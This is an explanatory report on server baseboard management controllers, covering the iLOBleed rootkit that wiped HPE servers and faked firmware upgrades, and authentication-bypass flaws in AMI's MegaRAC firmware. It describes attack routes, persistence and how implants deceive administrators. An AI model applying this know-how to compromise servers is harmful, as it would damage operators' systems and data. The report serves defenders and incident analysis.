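# iLOBleed and attacks through server baseboard management controllers

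## What is a baseboard management controller?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is off. In 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, malicious code inside the BMC of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers that repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. GPU servers for AI also have BMCs, and the DGX H100 relies on one for remote management, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

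The host is the server's main processors, memory, disks and operating system. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines BMCs as "trusted components designed into a computer's hardware" that operate separately from the host's operating system and firmware. Firmware is the software that a device keeps in its own permanent memory and runs when it starts. Managing a server through a BMC is called out-of-band management. It is useful to people who run thousands of machines in a building they rarely visit, because they can view a server's screen and restart it remotely even when its operating system has crashed and will not start again.

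### A second computer on the board

In *Lights Out*, a talk for the Black Hat security conference, HD Moore (2026) called the BMC a separate machine. The controller does have its own processor, working memory and flash chip, which holds its software, settings and user accounts.

A BMC's processor is modest. The AST2600, a common BMC chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED, has two ARM Cortex-A7 cores and one smaller core, according to ServeTheHome's *Aspeed AST2600 Launched as Your Next-Gen BMC*; the chip before it had a single core at 800 MHz. This is still enough to run Linux. *PMFault* (2023), a study of attacks on server processors through their management chips, found five partitions in the firmware of a Supermicro X11 board, the second of which held a Linux operating system. HPE's controller, Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), uses a different design. Moore found that it held a single 24-megabyte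 image built on a real-time operating system called INTEGRITY, with no ordinary file system.

A server that is switched off but plugged in still supplies standby power to parts of its board, and the BMC runs on that power. The controller therefore starts before the host and keeps running after the host shuts down. Moore points out that only cutting the mains power stops it. HPE presents this as a convenience, advertising that iLO begins monitoring the hardware as soon as someone connects a power cord and a network cable, with no software on the host.

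Some BMCs have a dedicated network port, which the administrator can connect to a separate management network. Others share one of the host's ports and pass their traffic through the host's network card over a side connection on the board. In HPE's version, the controller keeps its own network address so that the card can separate the controller's traffic from the host's. Sharing saves a cable per server, but it also puts the controller behind the access rules written for the server, quite possibly by someone who didn't know the BMC was using the same connection. Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* cautions that a BMC may remain reachable through the shared port even after the management cable is unplugged.

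Most BMCs are a permanent part of the motherboard. A newer standard, the Datacenter Secure Control Module, moves the controller onto a plug-in card, so an operator can replace it without replacing the motherboard. NVIDIA's NVL72 GPU rack uses a module with the same electrical connections in a slightly smaller format, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

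### What an administrator can do with it

One login to the controller gives roughly the powers of a person standing at the machine with a keyboard, a screen and a USB stick. An administrator can:

- switch the host on or off, or force it to restart;
- see the host's screen and use its keyboard and mouse over the network, from the first start-up messages onwards;
- start the host from a disk image on a remote computer, which the controller presents to the host as if it were a USB drive (a common way to install an operating system remotely);
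- update the controller's firmware, and on many servers the host's start-up firmware as well;
- read temperatures, fan speeds, power draw and the log of hardware faults.

None of this involves the host's operating system, so a password for that system does not protect against someone who has the controller's password. Someone who steals a BMC password can do harm without exploiting a software flaw, because starting the server from an unfamiliar disk image is a supported feature. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) lists abuses that include altering data on attached disks and disabling Secure Boot, the check that lets a host start only approved software.

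### IPMI and Redfish

Administrators mostly send these requests through management software, which uses one of two standard protocols. The older is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), whose first version dates from September 1998, according to the revision history in Intel, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell's *Intelligent Platform Management Interface Specification v1.5* (2002). It uses short coded commands and replies to do things like read a sensor, restart the machine or set a user's password. Intel explains in the version 2.0 specification that the same core commands work over a network or a connection inside the server, and only the message format around them differs. The newer protocol is Redfish, which the industry standards body DMTF launched in 2015. It uses ordinary web technology, so a program queries a BMC much as it would any online service. DMTF introduced it partly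 because every vendor had extended IPMI in its own proprietary way, as DMTF's president complained in Data Center Knowledge's *New DMTF Server Management Standard Supports JSON, REST APIs*.

IPMI also has a security problem built into the standard. Jessie Frazelle, in *Opening up the Baseboard Management Controller* (2019), traced it to an assumption that management networks would be separate and trusted. During an IPMI 2.0 login, the controller returns a value computed from the account's password before the other side has proved its identity. Anyone who can reach the controller and name a valid account can collect that value and test password guesses against it offline, where no lockout applies. Because the calculation needs the password itself, the controller must also store passwords in a recoverable form, instead of keeping only a one-way hash as a well-run website would. A vendor that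 changed either behaviour would no longer conform to the standard.

The companies behind IPMI announced in a joint statement on Intel's website (2020) that they planned no further updates, and pointed to Redfish as a more modern choice. DMTF is still updating Redfish and issued a new release in April 2026, according to its *Redfish Schema Bundle Readme* (2026). But data centres are slow to drop old protocols. HPE recommends Redfish but still offers IPMI for compatibility, and an administrator who uses only Redfish may have IPMI switched on without having thought about it.

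### Over the network, or from the host

An outsider who can reach the controller's network port needs a valid login or a flaw in the controller's software to get in. The usual defence is to put all the BMCs on a separate management network that few people can reach.

That defence does not stop attacks that start on the host. Every BMC has connections to the host inside the server, and an administrator logged in to the operating system can use them to configure the controller. The designers of many BMCs assumed that anyone with full control of the host should be allowed to manage the controller too. OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, requires no login on the internal channel and gives every command that arrives there administrator rights. Moore found that the firmware of iLO 4, an older generation of HPE's controller, similarly accepts requests because of where they come from, without requiring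 a password. An intruder who has taken over the operating system, for instance through a flaw in a web application, may therefore be able to get into the controller without using the management network.

IPMI 2.0 includes an optional "firmware firewall" that lets a BMC refuse chosen commands from a chosen connection. In Intel's example, several servers in a chassis share one management bus, and the firewall would stop software on one server from resetting another. OpenBMC has a similar filter for the internal channel, though Moore notes that someone has to turn it on.

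Moore also lists a third position, on the bus that connects the controller to components such as power supplies and network cards. To use it, an attacker needs a tampered or counterfeit part, or one whose firmware has already been maliciously changed, so it is a much less convenient starting point.

### What a reinstall leaves behind

The normal response to a compromised server is to erase it and start again. However, reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks does not change the BMC's software, which is stored on a separate chip, or its settings and accounts. An administrator account that an intruder created on the BMC will therefore still work after the reinstallation.

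A firmware implant is harder to deal with than an account, which at least appears in a list that somebody can check. The implant is malicious code stored in a device's firmware, so reinstalling the operating system does not remove it. Installing clean firmware may not remove it either, because on most servers the controller performs its own update and reports its own version number, and an implant can falsify both. iLOBleed did this by simulating the upgrade, and it stayed in place.

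Security software on the host, such as antivirus and endpoint monitoring tools, is little help because it runs under the host's operating system and cannot see the code on the BMC, which is a separate computer. According to joint NSA and CISA guidance from June 2023, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, such tools are ineffective against a compromised BMC.

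A defender needs a check that does not depend on the suspect code. A root of trust is a component, usually in hardware, that checks firmware before it runs and on which all later checks depend. If someone has altered the firmware, the check fails and the device can refuse to start it. According to the same guidance, a root of trust may be a dedicated security chip, a protected area inside the main processor or a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard chip for storing keys and measurements. The guidance also warns that a server may contain a TPM and still collect no integrity data about its BMC.

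Older servers tend to have less of this protection. The firmware that *PMFault* examined on the Supermicro X11 board carried no signature for a root of trust to verify. Supermicro lists root-of-trust support among the features of the AST2600 in its later boards, and ServeTheHome reported that ASPEED's next chip, the AST2700, has a root of trust called Caliptra built into the silicon. Even a perfect check at start-up establishes only that the firmware is the vendor's own, and that firmware can still contain flaws that an attacker exploits once it is running.

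### Who makes the controllers

Several companies usually contribute to one BMC. ASPEED supplies the chip in a large share of the world's servers, and according to ServeTheHome, anyone who has a server probably has at least one ASPEED chip. Its main competitor is Nuvoton. In June 2024, ASPEED announced the AST2700, which has four 64-bit cores, and expected mass production in 2025 (ASPEED Technology, 2024), so the older, simpler chips will remain in service for years.

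The firmware often comes from another company. American Megatrends (AMI) sells a package called MegaRAC, which server makers adapt to their own boards. AMI's *MegaRAC Development Kit for the AST2600 BMC*, for example, combines ASPEED hardware with AMI firmware for engineers to practise on. A server sold under a third company's brand may therefore contain ASPEED's chip and AMI's firmware, and its owner may never have heard of either supplier.

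This arrangement spreads flaws widely and slows repairs. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a BMC firmware package common in data centres. The code turned out to be AMI's, so AMI had to write the patches and then coordinate fixes with its customers, the server makers. NVIDIA published its own vulnerability notices in parallel so that its customers would not have to wait for the rest of the supply chain.

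OpenBMC began out of frustration with closed firmware of this kind. Facebook started a project called OpenBMC in 2014, IBM and Rackspace started another with the same name in 2015, and the two later merged. OpenBMC is now a Linux Foundation project, and its listed steering committee has members from Google, Meta, IBM, Microsoft, Arm and Intel. Outsiders can inspect its code, which they cannot easily do with proprietary firmware. Open and commercial firmware overlap, though, because AMI builds its newest product, MegaRAC OneTree, on OpenBMC.

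The large server makers sell their controllers under their own names. Dell's is iDRAC and Lenovo's is XCC. Supermicro uses ASPEED chips, and the command shell that *PMFault* describes on its X11 board carries the name of another firm, ATEN. HPE does more of the work in-house than most, and iLO is its own chip together with the firmware that runs on it. A flaw in iLO therefore tends to affect only HPE's products, while one in MegaRAC can affect a dozen brands. HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers use iLO 4, Gen10 uses iLO 5, Gen11 and some Gen12 models use iLO 6, and the rest of Gen12 uses iLO 7. Amnpardaz found the iLOBleed implant in iLO 4.

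## What was iLOBleed, and how strong is the evidence for it?

iLOBleed was a rootkit, meaning malicious code that preserves an intruder's access to a machine and hides itself from the machine's owner. Amnpardaz, which is based in Tehran and makes the Padvish antivirus, published its analysis on 28 December 2021. Nearly all public knowledge of the case comes from that analysis, which The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* quotes at length.

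### What Amnpardaz reported

Since 2020 Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents in which intruders broke into Iranian organisations and then hid in the iLO of their servers. It did not name the victims. According to Security Affairs, the firm wrote that it had been monitoring the malware and knew of no earlier report of real-world malware in iLO firmware.

IT World Canada reported that the attackers had added their own module to the controller's firmware and altered several of the original modules. They had disguised the added module, which Amnpardaz called Implant.ARM.iLOBleed.a, as an ordinary part of the iLO firmware.

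The implant wiped the server's disks repeatedly. Amnpardaz wrote that the attackers "were not satisfied with one-time destruction" and had set the code to erase the disks at intervals. The firm guessed that they wanted to destroy the server again after its administrator had reinstalled the operating system. The restored server would later lose everything again, with no sign of a new break-in.

The implant also blocked firmware upgrades while reporting that they had succeeded. It displayed the new version number in the web console and wrote the log entries that a real upgrade would have produced. Most security advice would recommend upgrading the firmware first, so administrators who followed that advice were the most likely to be deceived.

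Accounts differ on when the wiping began. Secplicity, a security blog, wrote that the attackers triggered the wipe after researchers discovered the malware. But Amnpardaz wrote that by the time its team found the malware, the attackers "had decided to wipe the server's disks". The wiping therefore probably came first. Repeated data loss on a server may even be why someone called in Amnpardaz, though this is a guess.

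### The wrong login page

The attackers made one visible mistake. HPE changed iLO 4's login page from blue to black and white in version 2.55, according to Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*. An infected controller that had supposedly received version 2.55 showed that number on a login page with the version 2.30 design, because the upgrade had never happened. *The iLOBleed Implant*, by Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, reproduces Amnpardaz's pictures of the two pages.

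This clue appears only after somebody has tried to upgrade to a version with the new design. An infected controller that nobody had tried to upgrade would presumably show version 2.30 on a version 2.30 page and look like any other neglected machine. Amnpardaz also warned that the attackers might correct the page in future, according to SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*.

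A better test than checking the colour of the login page would be to read the firmware off the controller and compare it with a clean copy. Amnpardaz published checksums, short values computed from a file's contents, for both the original and the infected firmware. But HPE gives owners no normal way to read the firmware in an iLO. Amnpardaz extracted it by exploiting known flaws in older versions, and the scanning tool it released as open source in January 2022 does the same. Critical Insight advised its readers against running the tool, partly because it might breach HPE's warranty, and suggested asking HPE's support staff for help instead.

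### A flaw from 2017

Version 2.30 is an old release with a serious flaw, which Fabien Périgaud of the security firm Synacktiv, Alexandre Gazet of Airbus and Joffrey Czarny discovered in February 2017. It is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2017-12542, and was an error in how iLO 4's web server handled memory. An attacker who could reach the controller's web interface over the network could take full control of it without logging in. They could create an administrator account or run their own code, which could read the passwords that iLO 4 stored as plain text. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

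*Subverting your server through its BMC* (Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny, 2018) gives the disclosure timeline. Airbus's security response team reported the flaw to HPE on 27 February 2017, and HPE acknowledged the report the next day. On 5 May, HPE released version 2.53, which fixed the flaw, but did not announce the fix. Airbus asked for a CVE number in July, and HPE published a security bulletin on 24 August. Owners therefore had no public reason to hurry to install the fix for almost sixteen weeks after its release.

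Many did not install the fix after the bulletin either. The three researchers counted about 3,600 iLO 4 controllers reachable from the internet in September 2017, of which 15% ran a version with the fix. By January 2018, about a third of roughly 3,800 did. Nearly 300 controllers still ran version 2.30, whose login page later revealed iLOBleed. Moore calls CVE-2017-12542 the most exploited flaw in iLO.

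Périgaud and his colleagues also demonstrated a firmware backdoor that could make an attacker's access permanent. iLO 4 checked the digital signature on an update before installing it, and at every start each part of the firmware checked the signature of the next part before running it. However, an intruder who was already running code on the controller could bypass the check on updates and write altered firmware directly to the flash chip. Because no hardware checked the first part of the firmware, the controller would then start as usual. The researchers also noted that iLO 4 would accept an older official version in place of a newer one, which became important in the argument over HPE's response.

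The researchers' design let an upgrade go ahead and then put the backdoor into the new version, whereas iLOBleed blocked the upgrade and faked the result, which is why the old login page remained. In this respect the implant found in Iran was cruder than the published research, which matters for any attempt to infer who wrote it from its sophistication.

All this was public by early 2018, about two years before the first incidents that Amnpardaz investigated. The central claim, a persistent implant in iLO 4 firmware, therefore required no new scientific discovery, although the earlier research does not establish how the attackers got in.

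### HPE's response, and whether iLO 5 was safe

In a press statement that appears in The Hacker News' *HP Rootkit Data Wiping Attacks* (2021), HPE said it had disclosed and patched the flaw in 2017, and that customers who had followed its advice or moved to iLO 5 were not susceptible. A customer notice from HPE (2022), first issued on 6 January and revised twice by 10 February, named CVE-2017-12542. It listed iLO 4 as affected and iLO 2, iLO 3 and iLO 5 as unaffected.

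HPE's statements did not quite agree with each other. In TechTarget's *Threat actors target HPE iLO hardware with rootkit attack*, an HPE spokesperson said the attackers had used "vulnerabilities" that HPE had patched in 2018. The plural may have been a slip, or it may refer to two flaws from 2018 that Eclypsium mentions in connection with iLOBleed. According to Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny (2021) in *HPE iLO 5 security*, one bypasses the signature check on updates and the other bypasses iLO 5's check on its firmware at start-up. If the spokesperson meant those two, the blanket statement that iLO 5 was unaffected looks more doubtful, because one of them is a flaw in iLO 5.

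Amnpardaz disagreed with HPE on the company's own support forum. A customer had opened the thread *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022) to ask for an official notice, and another had posted a reply from HPE's support staff saying much the same as the notice. On 14 January a poster who identified himself as working for Amnpardaz warned that owners who relied on this might believe they were safe when they were not. He gave two reasons:

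- If the implant was already in the controller, installing HPE's patch would only appear to work.
- If the controller was clean and fully patched, an attacker could still install an older, vulnerable version, infect that, and then restore the newer version number.

The newer Gen10 servers, which have iLO 5, include a setting that prevents such downgrades, but it was off by default. The poster knew of no equivalent for older servers.

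He added that his firm had seen "these attacks" affect the firmware of fully patched servers from G7 to G10, HPE's names for successive server generations. Yet he also wrote that Amnpardaz had found the persistent malware, iLOBleed itself, only in iLO 4, and he did not explain what had happened to the G7 and G10 machines. The claim about fully patched servers may be the most alarming one in this case, since it would mean that somebody had tampered with servers that HPE considered safe, but it rests on one sentence in a forum.

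Eclypsium agreed with Amnpardaz on the general point, warning that Gen10 servers could also be affected, despite their hardware root of trust, if they allowed firmware downgrades.

HPE's statement was accurate for the implant as Amnpardaz had found it, because CVE-2017-12542 is a flaw in iLO 4 and nobody has publicly described a copy of iLOBleed in iLO 5. A downgrade would not change that directly, since an iLO 5 controller can go back only to an earlier version of iLO 5, which never contained the iLO 4 flaw. It would bring back the flaws of early iLO 5 firmware, but an attacker would need a different implant to exploit them. Eclypsium's warning is therefore best read as a warning about future attacks of this type, and it seems right about those.

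HPE's advice to install patched firmware gave iLO 4 owners less protection than it seemed to. The patch closed the route for an outsider with no login, but it did less against an intruder who already had administrator rights on the host, because iLO 4 accepts firmware from the host, including old versions. On a server that was already infected, the implant was built to fake the update that HPE recommended.

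### How many controllers were exposed

Soon after Amnpardaz's report, Eclypsium searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 7,799 iLO controllers. Of these, 5,126 were iLO 4 and 2,322 were iLO 3. The remaining 351 would be iLO 5, since the versions in the search ran from iLO 3 to iLO 5. On 44 of the controllers, the public login page showed obvious signs of ransomware, a different kind of attack from iLOBleed.

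The total counts controllers that strangers could reach around the turn of 2022, not infections. Eclypsium wrote that all of them would be exposed to iLOBleed without a hardware root of trust, which is a broad claim. HPE listed iLO 3 as unaffected by the 2017 flaw, and the figure of 5,126 does not separate patched iLO 4 controllers from unpatched ones. On the other hand, Eclypsium could only see controllers on the open internet. Intruders already inside a company's network, or on the host itself, could reach many more.

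A second count came from volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, who scan the internet for vulnerable systems and warn the owners. Janssen (2022), in *Report DIVD-2021-00039*, recorded 8,315 addresses with vulnerable iLO systems on 1 January 2022. The volunteers sent their first warnings on 7 January, and when they scanned again on 15 February they found 281 vulnerable addresses. The 97% fall in six weeks is remarkable for equipment that owners had left unpatched for years. Janssen does not record how many owners installed an update and how many took the controller off the internet, which is much quicker.

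Neither count could have revealed much about iLOBleed itself. Internet scanners generally rely on the version a controller reports, and iLOBleed falsified that version after an attempted upgrade. The second scan could therefore have counted an infected controller as upgraded if its owner had tried to upgrade it in response to the warning.

### One report and many retellings

The Hacker News, The Record, SecurityWeek, TechTarget and the other outlets that covered iLOBleed all worked from Amnpardaz's report, often from the same few sentences. None of them examined an infected machine, so the number of articles makes the evidence look broader than it is. Some also added errors. For instance, The Record and Critical Insight both describe iLO as an add-on card, but Périgaud and his colleagues showed that it is built into the motherboard of the servers in question.

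No outside laboratory appears to have published its own analysis of the infected firmware either. Other firms normally publish one within weeks of a report like this, after finding the same malware among their own customers or obtaining a sample. Those sources were missing here because antivirus software on the host does not collect BMC firmware, and owners could not easily extract it. Critical Insight called Amnpardaz's checksums "alleged". Someone who already has an infected image can use a checksum to recognise it, but people without the image cannot use the checksum to learn what the code does.

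Amnpardaz also had a commercial interest. Padvish's *HP iLO Security* advertises a service for detecting and fixing hidden threats in iLO firmware, and presents the discovery of iLOBleed as a major breakthrough. Such promotion is ordinary for the industry, and Eclypsium also used its article to recommend its own products. The commercial interest is still a reason to want a second opinion, but none exists.

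Several things support Amnpardaz's account. The firm made specific claims that others could have disproved, including the checksums and the mismatched login page, and it released its scanner as open source. Périgaud and his colleagues had already shown that an attacker could alter iLO 4's firmware and make the change survive an upgrade. A controller that can restart the host from any disk image could easily wipe its disks. HPE, which had the best technical knowledge of iLO and a strong motive to object if the report was wrong, did not dispute that the rootkit existed, and its notice told customers which flaw to patch. Specialists have continued to accept the case, and Moore still listed iLOBleed in 2026 as an implant found resident in iLO 4.

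HPE's acceptance is limited evidence because the company attributed the attacks to a flaw it had already fixed, which was a convenient explanation for it. Amnpardaz, which had investigated the infected servers, did not know how the attackers had got in. It thought they could have come through the controller's network port or from the host's operating system, and it pointed out that owners cannot switch iLO off completely. The version 2.30 login page fits HPE's explanation, since 2.30 contains the 2017 flaw, but it fits a firmware downgrade equally well.

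According to TechTarget, the attackers had wiped the data on the server. This presumably destroyed any record on the host of how they got in, which may explain why that question remained unanswered.

It is very likely that iLOBleed existed and did roughly what Amnpardaz described. The wiping is somewhat less certain than the implant, because outsiders have only the firm's word for what happened on its clients' servers. There is hardly any evidence on scale, since "several incidents" could mean three servers or three hundred. All of the incidents were in Iran, but that may reflect where an Iranian antivirus company has its customers as much as the attackers' choice of targets.

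### Who did it

Amnpardaz did not name the attackers. It classed them as advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and patient groups that often work for a government, because of the cost of such an attack. SecurityWeek added that people suspect the United States and Israel of earlier sophisticated cyberattacks on Iran, but neither it nor Amnpardaz offered technical evidence connecting either country to iLOBleed.

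The argument from effort is weaker than it first appears, because the effort required is roughly known. Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny (2018), in *Backdooring your server through its BMC*, put their whole iLO 4 study at about five person-months, including working out the structure of an undocumented operating system, finding the flaw and building the backdoor. Their later talk, *Riding the lightning* (2019), gave a figure of more than 200 days for iLO 4 and iLO 5 together, and listed scripts for analysing and modifying the firmware among the results. Their iLO 4 tools were public after the 2018 talks, according to Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device*.

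Anyone who started in 2019 could therefore build on existing work. They would still have needed considerable skill to write a module that wiped disks and faked upgrades without crashing the controller. But a competent criminal group or a small contractor could probably have managed it, and the neglected login page does not suggest unlimited resources. A state may well have been responsible, given that the known targets were Iranian and nobody has reported a ransom demand, but the implant's technical difficulty is only weak evidence for that.

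### Why wipe the disks?

Amnpardaz concluded that the malware's purpose was "maximum stealth" and could not understand why the attackers would use it to destroy data, which makes discovery more likely. It called the decision a "blatant mistake". On this view, the attackers gave up a hidden and nearly permanent position from which they could have kept spying for years, perhaps while trying to cover their tracks.

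This has some merit, because a program meant only for destruction has little need to survive a firmware upgrade that might be months away, and the attackers had put a lot of effort into faking upgrades convincingly. Amnpardaz also said the implant could run any command it received, which suggests a general tool for controlling servers, with wiping as one of its uses. The Record, however, observed that the attackers appeared to have used it only for wiping.

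The repeated wiping is hard to explain as a way of covering tracks. One wipe removes the logs and files on the host. A second wipe, after the administrator has reinstalled everything, removes very little incriminating evidence and gives the administrator a strong reason to suspect something underneath the operating system. Attackers who only wanted to leave quietly would have done better to wipe the disks once or, better still, not at all.

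Repeated wiping makes much more sense if the aim was sabotage. Organisations recover from an ordinary wiper by restoring their backups, often within days. An implant that wipes each restored server again can keep undoing that recovery, but only until someone examines the controller. Hiding the implant and faking upgrades would then keep it in place while the victim tried one repair after another. Secplicity read the report in roughly this way, and took the main aim to be wiping the drives and staying hidden.

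Sabotage is the better explanation of the wiping, though it may not have been the plan from the start. The intruders could have installed the implant to spy and received different orders later, or used it to spy on some servers and wipe others. Telling which happened would require knowing what the implant did between its installation and the first wipe, which nobody has published.

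## How did flaws in AMI's MegaRAC firmware open servers from many makers?

A flaw in AMI's MegaRAC can appear in servers from many makers, while the iLO 4 flaw of 2017 affected one company's servers. Eclypsium published three sets of MegaRAC flaws between 2022 and 2025, in addition to the 18 that NVIDIA's researchers found. In June 2025 the US government confirmed that attackers had used one of the flaws Eclypsium published.

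### One supplier, many brands

Eclypsium's *BMC&C* (2022) names 17 companies known to have used MegaRAC, among them Asus, Dell EMC, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA. A listed company's servers are not necessarily vulnerable. Inspur, for example, confirmed that the 2022 flaws did not affect its products. A server's brand is also not a reliable guide to whether it uses MegaRAC. According to Network World, HPE uses iLO in its mainstream ProLiant servers but MegaRAC in other lines such as Cray and Apollo.

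Nobody has published a proper count of the servers that run MegaRAC. Eclypsium's estimates range from hundreds of thousands to potentially millions, but it doesn't say how it reached them. For a single operator, the total matters less than how data centres buy equipment. Cloud companies order the same model in bulk to keep their servers interchangeable, so one flaw may be present in thousands of machines on the same management network.

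Fixes also have to pass through the server makers. Each maker must merge AMI's fix into its own version of MegaRAC, test it on each model and release it under its own version number before operators can install it.

AMI also depends on other people's code. Eclypsium found that the MegaRAC version it tested in 2022 contained an outdated copy of an open-source library, with a flaw that the library's developers had fixed that June.

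### The leaked code and the flaws of 2022

In August 2022 Eclypsium learned that someone had posted confidential AMI material online, including source code. Eclypsium's July 2023 *BMC&C* follow-up explained that criminals had used ransomware to attack Gigabyte, one of AMI's customers, and had stolen the material there rather than from AMI itself.

The archive had been on the criminals' website for more than a year. Eclypsium thought few people had managed to use it, because the download kept failing and the criminals had forgotten to link the last part. Its researchers got that part by guessing the file's address. Others could have done the same, so the researchers looked for flaws that an attacker might find in the code, starting with Redfish because it is reachable over the network. They found five flaws, of which Eclypsium published three in December 2022 and held back two until January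 2023 to give AMI more time.

| Flaw | What an attacker needs | Result | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-40259, command execution through Redfish | Any account on the controller, even one with very limited rights | Full control of the controller | 9.9 |
| CVE-2022-40242, a default password | Network access, on devices where the account is active | Full control of the controller | 8.3 |
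| CVE-2022-26872, interception of password resets | A username, and a user who completes a reset at the right moment | A new password of the attacker's choosing | 8.3 |
| CVE-2022-2827, disclosure of usernames | Network access | Confirmation of which accounts exist | 7.5 |
| CVE-2022-40258, weak protection of stored passwords | A stolen password file | Faster cracking of the passwords in it | 5.3 |

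The scores don't reliably show which flaw was easiest to use. Using the default password required no account and no technical skill, yet it scored lower than the flaw that needed a login. Eclypsium found that others had mentioned the password online as early as 2014, so the password for some servers had been public for eight years.

An attacker could also combine the flaws by confirming that an account existed, guessing its password, and then using the command-execution flaw to gain full control. This would work even with a forgotten account that had hardly any rights.

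By the end of January 2023, Gigabyte, Hitachi Vantara, HPE, Intel, Lenovo and NetApp had issued advisories. NVIDIA planned its update for May, five months after the first disclosure. Fixes for some models may have taken much longer. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in HPE Cloudline CL4150 Gen10 Server* (January 2025) lists CVE-2022-40259. This is weak evidence of a two-year delay, because the bulletin may have recorded an older fix late.

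### The pair of 2023

On 20 July 2023 Eclypsium disclosed two more flaws, which together were worse than any of the first five. The first, CVE-2023-34329, affected the internal channel through which the host can send Redfish requests to its own controller. Server makers could choose whether requests on this channel needed a login. If a maker did not require one, the controller used information supplied by the sender to distinguish requests from inside the server from those that arrived over the network. An outsider could therefore make a request appear to come from inside, and the controller would carry it out without requiring a password.

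The second flaw, CVE-2023-34330, was a firmware development tool that AMI had left switched on, though servers on sale should not have it. The tool let a programmer send new code to the Redfish service through the internal channel, and the controller would run that code with full rights.

The flaws scored 9.1 and 8.2 separately. The first gave an outsider administrator privileges but did not let them run their own code, and the second required either a login or access to the host. Together they scored 10, because an outsider could pretend to be the host and then send code through the developers' tool. If the server maker had required a login on the internal channel, the attacker would have needed an account first, though one with the lowest privileges would have been enough.

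Eclypsium withheld the technical details because the whole attack would have fitted on one line. It reported that its team had written working attack code within hours, and it saw no reason why a government or criminal group could not do the same.

The leak made this research easier but wasn't essential. MegaRAC's firmware files are not encrypted, so a skilled person can download one from a maker's website and reconstruct enough of the code to find the same flaws. NVIDIA's researchers worked this way, without source code.

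### CVE-2024-54085

Eclypsium went back to study AMI's fix for the 2023 login bypass. The fix had closed the original hole, but the researchers found another with almost the same effect, which they described on 18 March 2025 in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*.

The underlying mistake was again that the controller accepted the sender's claim that a request came from inside the server. A web server on the controller receives each Redfish request, and a second program decides whether it needs a login. The two programs interpreted the sender's information differently, so a false claim could pass through the web server and cause the second program to skip the login. Eclypsium could not tell whether AMI's earlier fix had been incomplete or some other change had introduced the new flaw.

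An attacker needs no account and no help from a user. They can create an administrator account and log in normally, which gives them the remote screen, the power controls and everything else a BMC offers an administrator. In Eclypsium's podcast *BTS #54* (2025), recorded on 2 July, Vlad Babkin, who discovered the flaw, called it probably one of the easiest to exploit. The bypass alone does not let an attacker run code on the controller. That requires a second flaw or a suitable setting, which an administrator account makes much easier to find.

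The severity score of 10 applies when the controller is reachable from the internet. If the attacker must first get onto the management network, as is probably the case in most data centres, Eclypsium's score falls to 9.6 on the older version of the scale and 9.4 on the newer one, both still critical.

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in three products, with different degrees of certainty:

- On HPE's Cray XD670, a GPU server, it tested two firmware versions on a real machine and a third, newer one in emulation.
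- On the Asus RS720A-E11-RS24U it tested the firmware only in emulation.
- For a device from ASRockRack it examined the code without running it.

These were the products Eclypsium had examined, but the full list is longer. The affected MegaRAC versions are 12.0 to 12.6 and 13.0 to 13.4. NIST, the US standards agency, also lists nine NetApp models in its official record, and Eclypsium's staff later mentioned Lenovo servers and Dell switches.

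A search on Shodan in March 2025 found roughly 1,000 MegaRAC controllers on the public internet. Censys, which also scans the internet, counted 4,110 in its *July 2 Advisory* (2025). It recognised the devices by security certificates that AMI appeared to have issued but could not read their firmware versions, so its figure covers devices that might have the flaw. Some owners had presumably installed the fix by then.

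### From AMI to the operator

The fix for CVE-2024-54085 can be followed most closely on the Cray XD670:

- **28 November 2024:** AMI reserved a CVE number for the flaw, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025), so it knew of the problem by then.
- **29 January 2025:** HPE's corrected firmware, version 1.19, carries this date, according to Cyware's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025).
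- **11 March 2025:** AMI made the flaw public and announced its patches. HPE published its own bulletin the same day, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) told its readers on 12 March.
- **25 June 2025:** CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.
- **16 July 2025:** US federal agencies had to have fixed the flaw, applied other protections or stopped using the product.

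About seven and a half months passed between the date the number was reserved and the deadline. AMI had told HPE about the flaw early enough for a fix to be ready on the day of the announcement. The January date may be when HPE built the firmware rather than when customers could download it, since Eclypsium's March report still described version 1.17 as the latest.

Other owners waited longer. Gigabyte posted its notice, *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), on 25 April, 45 days after AMI's announcement, and still said only that the new firmware "will be available" on its product pages. Attackers could read about the flaw during those weeks, while Gigabyte's customers may have had no fix to install.

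Gigabyte's version numbers also make it hard to tell whether a server has the fix. AMI corrected the flaw in its versions 12.7 and 13.5, but Gigabyte's notice lists four different numbers, depending on the controller chip and the type of board. On some boards the fix begins at 12.61.35. An administrator with version 12.61.34 who knew only AMI's number could easily think the server was safe, because 61 is higher than 7.

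Advisory numbers can cause similar confusion. AMI's advisory on CVE-2024-54085 is numbered AMI-SA-2025003, but Supermicro's *AMI Security Advisory AMI-SA-2025003, March 2025* (2025) covers a different flaw, in the firmware that starts the host. Someone searching Supermicro's site for the BMC flaw could find that notice and install an update for the wrong flaw.

Babkin thought an owner who wants a definite answer has to try the bypass on the server. On 2 July 2025 Eclypsium published a test that does this. The company had avoided releasing such tools before, but reasoned that attackers now had the method.

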